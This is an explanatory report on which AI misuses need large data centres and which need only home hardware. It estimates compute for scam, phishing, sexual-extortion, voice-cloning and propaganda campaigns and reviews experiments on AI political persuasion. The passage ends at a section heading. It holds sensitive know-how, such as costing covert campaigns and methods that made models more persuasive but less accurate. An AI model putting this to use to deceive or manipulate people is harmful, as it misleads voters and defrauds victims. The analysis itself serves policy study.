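# Which misuse of frontier AI needs large data centres, and which needs only small or scattered hardware

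## What compute is needed for, and who can see it being used

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model, and also the hardware that does it. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, need so much compute that their developers build data centres that use as much power as a large city. Governments can watch these buildings and the chips inside them more easily than they can watch software. Some laws already attach duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of calculation, called a compute threshold.

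Whether monitoring hardware helps against misuse depends on what hardware the misuse needs. Some ways of harming people with AI require a data centre, while others require only a rented server or a gaming computer.

### Creating, running, adapting and copying a model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. To create the model, the developer's computers search for good values for those numbers. They go through text one token at a time (a token is the unit in which a model handles text, about three quarters of an English word). They predict the next token, compare the prediction with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been better. They do this trillions of times. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change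 the parameters. The program takes in text and uses the parameters to calculate one new token after another.

Adapting a model takes an intermediate amount of compute. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a modest amount of new text to teach it a subject or style. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying a model takes negligible computation because its parameters are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

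Three rules of thumb give the size of each job. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals.

- Training, in FLOP: about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Use, in FLOP per token: about 2 × active parameters
- Memory, in bytes: parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training needs the same two operations, plus about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each parameter contributed to the error.

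Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the model takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 6 × 10¹⁶ for a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Training therefore takes as much compute as 45 trillion tokens of use. If an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable round figure for training, one chip would need over 200 years to train the model, and a thousand chips would need about eleven weeks. One chip could do the arithmetic for a million tokens of use in two and a half minutes, though generating text is slower in practice because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take one chip about half a day.

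The compute used in real training runs is harder to estimate, because few developers publish the numbers. For GLM-4, a Chinese model of 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, had a published count of ten trillion training tokens and someone else's guess of 200 billion parameters. It used the formula to estimate 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a larger table of such estimates, Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 (close to the worked example), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the original GPT-4, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, a figure it marks as speculative.

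The scenario study *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. It puts the cost of bringing an existing open model up to the level of the previous frontier, through further training and distillation, at tens of millions. These figures come from modelling the industry rather than from company accounts, so the ratio of about forty to one is only a rough guide. Actual spending is on that scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

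Epoch AI estimates, however, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls around sixfold each year. At that rate the worked example would need 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 7.5 × 10²² after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score also drops five- to tenfold a year, although much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run.

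Whether a machine can run a model depends on its memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which makes the 30-billion-parameter model a 60 GB file. That is too big for any gaming card but fits comfortably on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Quantisation stores the parameters in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits the file shrinks to 15 GB, and one gaming card can hold it.

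The card does need a lot of memory, though. Epoch AI assumes that a model takes slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, plus about 6.6 GB of working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of up to about 40 billion. The example therefore needs the 32 GB card. If the model worked through a problem at great length, even that card would have too little memory, because 20,000 tokens need 15 GB of working memory, unless the user applied one of the known ways to reduce it.

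The word "active" in the second formula matters for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. It needs less calculation per token than the 30-billion example, but at 4 bits its file still takes up nearly 118 GB, which makes it awkward to fit on small hardware.

### Open-weight and closed models

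This arithmetic is useful only to someone who can get the model's parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and users reach the model only through interfaces that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers who publish weights frequently hold back the training data and other components, but this makes little difference for misuse because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune the model.

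The developer of a closed model can log what people ask, refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once somebody has downloaded it. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) lists as an advantage of locally hosted models that no data goes to any company. People who use these models for fraud get the same privacy.

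### From a home computer to a large data centre

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $34,000 on its release in 2022, and the power draw of a single AI chip at about 1,000 watts at full load. The middle two rows below use those figures and cover only the chips, not the rest of the machine or its cooling.

| Scale | Hardware | Price and power | Who could notice |
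|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | One gaming card, 32 GB of memory | Under $2,500 | Nobody |
| One server | Eight H100s, 640 GB together | About $270,000; 8 kilowatts | The cloud provider, if the user rents |
| Cluster | 1,000 H100s | About $34 million; 1 megawatt | The chip seller and the power company |
| Large data centre | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips | Tens of billions of dollars; up to about 1,000 megawatts | The model's developer, who sees the use; anyone at all, who sees the building |

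The last column needs qualification. A cloud provider has records of the customer's account, payments and hours of chip time, but these reveal little about what the customer computed. The provider can't see a server that a buyer keeps in a back room. A power company can see a one-megawatt load, but it can't tell from the meter whether the chips are training a model or doing something else.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these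 sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Photographs of a site's cooling equipment can show how much it can compute, but not whether it is running a single training run or the work of thousands of unrelated customers.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, July 2024) described how much policy relies on the conditions in the bottom row of this table, where a few companies use enormous machines and training runs are hard to conceal. Kembery expected small, open and decentralised models to weaken that basis for policy. Measurements since then support at least the part about small open models.

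A use of AI that needs little compute can still be visible to the model's developer. Someone who types a request to a closed chatbot on a phone uses a tiny share of someone else's data centre, and the developer may log the request. The same request to an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no record outside the house. For small uses, then, who can notice depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed, and hardly at all on the amount of compute.

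### How far smaller and open models trail the frontier

A home computer would matter much less for misuse if it could run only weak models. Its importance therefore depends a good deal on the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in models that run on smaller or freely available resources.

The main measurement for home computers is from August 2025. Epoch AI fitted one trend to the scores of the best open models that would fit on a single top gaming card and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the lag between them. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The usual summary is a lag of 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI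 warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The scores also came from existing test results, not trials on the card itself, so they may not reflect any quality the models lose when compressed to 4 bits.

Open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server or more, come closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that they were four months behind on average over the first five months of 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month estimate uses a lenient test, which treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. A cruder calculation gives about seven months, because the gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index,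 a combined measure of many benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, and because companies do not always release their best closed models.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks, quantifies the first of those reasons. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The data are patchy, and some of the private scores may exaggerate the gap, but a US government test is consistent with the higher range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

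Some estimates of the lag between open and closed models are much shorter, but they usually measure something else. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A month later, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and that its weights were due for release within days. Axios took this as a sign that the American lead had largely collapsed. One ranking by popular vote is weak evidence for that, and people who can download such a model may not have the hardware to run it.

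Later measurements do not show the lag collapsing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the institute's findings, puts open models about seven months behind in visual reasoning in September 2026 and gives a similar figure for cyber skills in October. It has no general figure newer than May's and no update for the gaming card. Six to ten months is a fair working range for the best open-weight models, and models run on a home computer probably trail by somewhat more.

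A lag of this length provides only temporary protection. Any capability that first appears in a closed model in January will probably appear in a downloadable one by autumn, and nobody can recall the file after its release.

### Four questions for each kind of misuse

The same four questions bring out how much any given misuse depends on large hardware.

1. Who had to train the model? If a company trained it at great expense and then published the weights, the misuser gets the result for the price of a download.
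2. What does it take to run it once? For the 30-billion-parameter example the answer is a gaming card, and for a closed model it is an account with the developer.
3. What does more compute add? It may bring more victims, or better results against each of them, or very little, if the bottleneck is money, laboratory skill or people.
4. Who could notice? That depends on whose hardware the misuser works on and who controls the model, and in some cases the first person in a position to notice is the victim.

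## Scams, cloned voices and fake images on home hardware

Fraud with AI mostly needs short texts, pictures and short clips of speech, all of which small models can produce. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated what hardware a whole campaign of such fakes would take. Puri, who works at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that rules aimed at large models leave small ones uncovered. He defines a small model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which a good gaming graphics card can hold at 4 bits per parameter.

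### Four campaigns, costed task by task

Puri based the size of each simulated campaign on real cases. One case is spear-phishing, which is fraud through messages written for a particular person or firm.

| Campaign | The real case | What he simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda botnet | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
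| Spear-phishing | Fraudsters posing as employees took more than $46 million from the network company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, an app of 2019 that made fake nudes from photos of clothed people, had over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Callers use the voice of a relative in trouble to ask for money | A live call, with one or two seconds for each reply |

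He ran popular open models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and recorded how much arithmetic and memory traffic each text, image or audio task required. For each campaign, he added up the tasks and divided the total by the time available to get the speed a chip would have to sustain.

Many of the inputs, such as the length of a post or the size of the model, are uncertain, so he repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range and kept the middle 95% of the results. He then multiplied the top of each resulting range by ten, in case the attacker's model did a lot of extra reasoning, and divided the bottom by ten, in case better software reduced the computation needed.

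Even after this widening, a single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip Apple puts in desktop computers, could cover a large part of the range for every campaign. Neither chip was under American export controls when he wrote. Ten V100s together exceeded the upper estimate for all the campaigns, and he found that ten cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

By the rules of thumb from the previous section, the botnet also needs little computing. At its largest it writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or ten million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for that, which is 25 minutes of arithmetic for one H100. With a tenfold safety margin, the work takes about four hours, and the campaign has at least two weeks. A gaming card is slower than an H100 but still fast enough.

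A phone call takes very little computation in total, but each reply has to come before the victim gets suspicious, so speed matters most. Holding a hundred calls at once would take much more hardware than holding them one after another. For the other three campaigns, extra compute mainly produces more output in the same time.

Puri expects the requirements to keep falling. He collected the scores of over 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and the size needed for other scores also fell.

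### How much the simulation proves

The simulation gives the cost of producing a certain quantity of material, but it doesn't show whether the material would fool anyone. Puri acknowledges this, saying that he assumed the use of small models and that it is "not totally proven" that they are good enough.

The evidence Puri cites for their quality is uneven. People in one experiment spotted computer-made faces only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and another experiment found much the same for synthetic speech. The models behind those fakes were tiny by current standards. Other researchers have found small language models persuasive on political questions. But the evidence on spear-phishing comes from a closed model, Claude 3.5, whose emails worked as well as those of human experts. Puri extends the result to small models because open models of up to about 32 billion parameters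 have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on popular vote.

That step is indirect but probably right by now. Claude 3.5 came out in 2024, and with a lag of 6 to 12 months, home-computer models would have caught up with it during 2025. The experiments do not cover long deceptions. Faking one face or one email convincingly is much easier than running a romance scam, in which the same invented person has to stay believable for weeks.

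The data are also old for a paper dated January 2026, since Puri consulted many of his sources in May 2025. The best model on the leaderboard then averaged only 52%, and he warns that developers may have tuned models to the tests. His estimate for text is probably too cautious, because newer small models do more with the same memory. His results do not show what a home computer can do with video, because he simulated none and a video clip takes far more calculation than a still picture.

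The link between a campaign's size and the harm it does is harder to establish. Puri chose the Brexit botnet because people think it influenced the referendum, but he does not measure that influence. Both the botnet and the Ubiquiti fraud happened before fraudsters had language models to write for them. In the Ubiquiti simulation, the attacker also already has access to the company's email accounts. Writing the emails was never the hard part of that crime, so automating the writing does not by itself make the crime easy.

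I would therefore read the ten chips as an upper bound on one ingredient.

### Would a lower limit help?

If these campaigns need little compute, a government might consider lowering its limits to cover them. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute behind five ordinary uses of AI in business and research. He concluded that each used more than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

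His own numbers only partly support this. The table compares his five estimates with a range for the botnet, which follows from his assumptions about posts and model sizes.

| Job | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| **Propaganda botnet, whole campaign** | **10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷** |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
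| Recognising objects from a self-driving car for four hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

Only the last job clearly uses more compute than the botnet. Two others overlap with the botnet's range, and the two office jobs use less. One of the office figures is too low, because Puri assumed 800,000 tokens a day, but 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens would receive ten million. The corrected figure is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the same as the smallest version of the botnet.

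The policy conclusion still holds, because it requires only that harmful and legitimate uses overlap in the compute they need. A limit low enough to catch the botnet would also catch the protein study and the advertising system, and probably the car. Puri adds that the compute for the protein study could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. He counts each token as a piece, but that would still be up to a few million posts.

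Such a limit would also require someone to measure what people compute on their own machines. Neither today's compute thresholds nor export controls on chips cover a person who already has the chip and downloads the model.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

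| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email fraud | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Technical support scams | $19 million | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million |
| Fake job applicants and offers | $13 million | $363 million |

The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to calls from a supposed relative in distress, the scam most closely tied to cloned voices. This is hard to reconcile with a survey that Puri quotes, in which a quarter of American adults said they had encountered an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. The survey came from McAfee, which sells security software, and it includes attempts in which nobody lost money, while the FBI counts only people who lost money, realised how, and filed a complaint.

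The figure for business email fraud raises a similar doubt. Puri writes that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver of such fraud, which cost $2.9 billion in 2023. But in 2025 only 1% of the losses were labelled as involving AI, less than Ubiquiti alone lost in 2015. The label surely misses many cases, because an email doesn't show whether AI wrote it, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. Some victims may also suspect AI where there was none. The true share could be several times the reported one, but nobody has measured it, and the FBI has no AI counts for 2023 or 2024.

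According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to make videos in which celebrities or executives recommend the investment. Much cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to talk to victims. More compute could replace some of that labour, and enough for a few thousand text conversations would cost these groups very little.

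Scammers still have to move the money, and payments are one place where the police can step in. Cryptocurrency featured in about three quarters of the AI-related losses. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024.

### Fake sexual images

It is unclear how large a role AI plays in sexual extortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about the crime in 2025 but does not say how many involved faked pictures. In the pattern it describes as more common, the criminal poses as someone the victim's age and persuades the victim to send real pictures. Across all kinds of extortion, 1,764 complaints mentioned AI. Puri links the growth of sexual extortion to DeepNude and its successors, but these figures are not enough to confirm that link or rule it out.

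The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and has them taken down, counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

The total grew much less, by 14% according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the charity counted the same way in both years, there were about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all stills, and the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. Stills have since become more common again. Analysts assessed 6,310 AI-made stills in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

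AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery remains a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. In 2025 the charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), compared with 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). That is roughly one in 640, although one report can contain many images. The IWF explains that analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only when they already know the child in it, so the real share must be higher.

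Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. A British service that helps them block intimate pictures of themselves received 420 such reports in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that the suspected fakes include pictures altered with ordinary editing software.

### Local models or somebody else's service

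None of these totals separates offenders who ran a model at home from those who used a website, though there is evidence of both. The FBI does not name the models involved in its AI complaints, and Puri found that reports of attacks rarely disclose which model was used.

DeepNude, the clearest case of local use, was a variant of a lightweight image model that ordinary hardware could run. When its original download page closed, other sites offered copies, and according to Puri, clones still circulate. The IWF warns that people can adapt image models with photographs of real abuse. Anyone who does that without a cooperative service needs the model's parameters, but could do the work on a rented server instead of at home.

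The same charity has found AI-made abuse images on chatbot services on the open web, on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media. It has also found single applications that need no technical skill. People who use these services need no hardware beyond a phone.

A hosted service can run an open-weight model instead of a closed model from a large developer, because somebody can put an open-weight model behind a website and charge for access. That operator sees every request but may not want to refuse any. In that case, the other companies most likely to notice misuse are those that rent it servers, carry its adverts or process its payments.

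Large developers look for misuse of their models. Puri mentions that OpenAI shut down accounts that were using its models for cyber attacks, and he expects this kind of monitoring to make offline models more attractive to criminals. He also points out that fraud is hard to recognise from the text alone, because the script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like one for ordinary telemarketing.

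The British government has chosen a rule for image generators that does not depend on compute, so it covers a model on a laptop as well as one on a server. The IWF describes an offence, introduced in a bill in February 2025, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce child abuse images. The Free Press Journal gives a maximum sentence of five years for developing one. However, the police need some other reason to search a laptop before they can find such a model on it.

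## Political persuasion: model size, tuning and reach

Puri's simulated propaganda botnet could write all its posts on a gaming graphics card, but posts do little unless they change what people think. If large models were much better at changing minds than small ones, whoever controlled the data centres would have an advantage that a home computer could not match. Since 2024, a group led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and AISI has run three sets of experiments that bear on this.

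All three measure persuasion in much the same way. People rate how far they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in average rating between those exposed to the AI's arguments and a control group. An effect of ten points means that the average rating was ten points higher, not that one person in ten changed sides.

### Single messages from small and large models

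Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same 10,000 general examples so that differences in tuning would not distort the comparison. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading closed models at the time. Each participant in the AI group read one message of about 200 words in favour of a policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. Others read a message by a human writer, and the control group read nothing.

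A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but each doubling of the parameters added only about 0.9 points, so a large model may need a hundred billion extra parameters for the same gain a small model gets from one billion. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, did not do significantly worse than either closed model. No model did significantly better than the human writers. Puri cites this experiment as showing that small models beat a human control group, but that group had read nothing.

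It is less certain that 7 billion parameters are enough in general. The researchers did not know the size of the closed models and assumed they had 300 billion parameters. At 0.9 points per doubling, a model with 7 billion should trail them by nearly five points, almost as much as the average effect. A curve that flattens at the top fits the data somewhat better, and on that curve a model with 3 trillion parameters would score less than one point higher than one with 300 billion. But each model wrote only 30 messages, and the lack of a significant difference between two models does not prove they are equally persuasive.

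The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Once they adjusted for those scores, size no longer predicted persuasion. They call this analysis exploratory, but it fits the flattening curve, because the closed models already had the maximum score and could not gain more by writing more coherently.

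### What makes a conversation persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which gives a better model more room to outperform a weaker one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change added to the effect.

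| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different tuning by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several draft replies, closed models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
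| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but a one-line change to a model's instructions increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. Among the models that companies had tuned themselves, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

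Personalisation did little to make messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant gain from having GPT-4 tailor messages to each reader. A campaign therefore doesn't need data on every voter. The value of conversation is more disputed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

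### A small model tuned to persuade

The most relevant result for small hardware concerns Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Training it took about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4o. With only general tuning for conversation, it moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then trained a second model, a reward model, to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn Llama drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The effect rose to about 9 points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

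Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the system they tested was not small, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. Anyone who copied it exactly would depend on a closed model whose developer can see the account. A small open model might judge the replies nearly as well, but they did not test one. They also fine-tuned Llama itself on about 9,000 successful conversations, which produces a model that runs without an outside service, but this did not measurably increase its persuasiveness.

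The experiment shows that tuning can make up for a fiftyfold difference in training compute. It doesn't show that a laptop alone can do this, but the untuned 8-billion-parameter model already had about two thirds of the effect.

Some of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing among draft replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. Larger models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

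The false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered much more than whether they were true. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs short of accurate ones.

### Debate champions and paid canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm (19 people) by 5.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6, although the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

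In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it. The contest rules probably exaggerated the gap a little, because they stopped anyone from pasting in prepared text, which a real canvasser could do.

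All six AI models were closed frontier models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested no small models, so the results don't show whether one running on a home computer would beat a debate champion. It might come close, since it can also write 300 words much faster than a person can type. It would probably make more mistakes, but the participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Home-computer models usually lag frontier models by 6 to 12 months, so about now they should be reaching the general ability of the models available when the experiments began in October 2025. It is not known whether persuasiveness follows the same lag.

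Training data may be harder to get than chips. AISI keeps most of the transcripts from these experiments private, partly because someone could use transcripts with measured effects to train persuasive models.

### The compute for a million conversations

Suppose a campaign holds a million conversations of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10⁹ tokens in all. This is generous, since six replies of 294 words come to only about 2,400 tokens and most people type far less than the chatbot. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the arithmetic is:

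- 8 billion parameters: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.3 days for one H100
- 30 billion parameters: 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 8.7 days for one H100

Real systems are slower, partly because the software may reprocess the conversation before each reply. With the same tenfold margin as for the botnet, the 30-billion-parameter model would take one H100 about three months, or a server with eight of them 11 days. Drafting twelve replies at every turn would take the 8-billion-parameter model up to five weeks on that server, not counting the time to run the reward model.

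A single gaming card writing one reply at a time at 50 tokens a second would need about three years to generate the million conversations, so a campaign with an election deadline would want a dozen cards or a rented server. That is still small hardware, unlike what monitoring a whole population would take. Training the 30-billion-parameter model took 9,000 times as much compute as the million conversations, but its developer has already done that training.

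More compute would allow more conversations, or a larger model that is a point or two more persuasive. More conversations are useful only if there are people to talk to.

### Finding people who will talk

Persuasive power is the effect of one conversation on a participant, and reach is the number of participants. Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three sets of experiments, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that research has focused too much on persuasive power. Digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person.

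Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured the cost of reaching people by buying Meta adverts that invited them to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on adverts and got 55 conversations, at a total cost of $3.68 each, including 5 cents to run the model. At those prices, a million conversations would cost about $3.6 million for adverts and $50,000 for computation.

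Paying people helped, but recruitment was still difficult. When the researchers offered a dollar for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. They calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults, about half the total, would produce 1.1 million such conversations. The computing for a million conversations would need one server.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video adverts. The comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot works as well on strangers as on paid participants, but that adverts keep only 1% of the effect they had in the survey. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted. At the median guess of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who changed their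 answer on one policy, such as college fees for undocumented immigrants, and people do not vote on single policies in most elections.

People running a covert campaign have to avoid notice as well as limit costs, and most ways of reaching an audience go through a company that can see some of what they do. A seller of adverts knows who paid and where the advert leads. A social network can see when somebody opened an account and how many strangers it writes to. An encrypted messaging service can't read the text, but it can see when an account contacts thousands of people, and recipients can read the messages and report them. Neither the companies nor the recipients can see the model, but the companies can close an account without that information.

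Hackenburg and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, platforms will tighten their checks on who is writing. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, so the present checks don't stop all such use.

The developers of popular chatbots, by contrast, already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This kind of influence does need data centres, to serve all those users. It is also the hardest kind for outsiders to detect, because the company exerting the influence would also hold the logs.

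### How long the effects last

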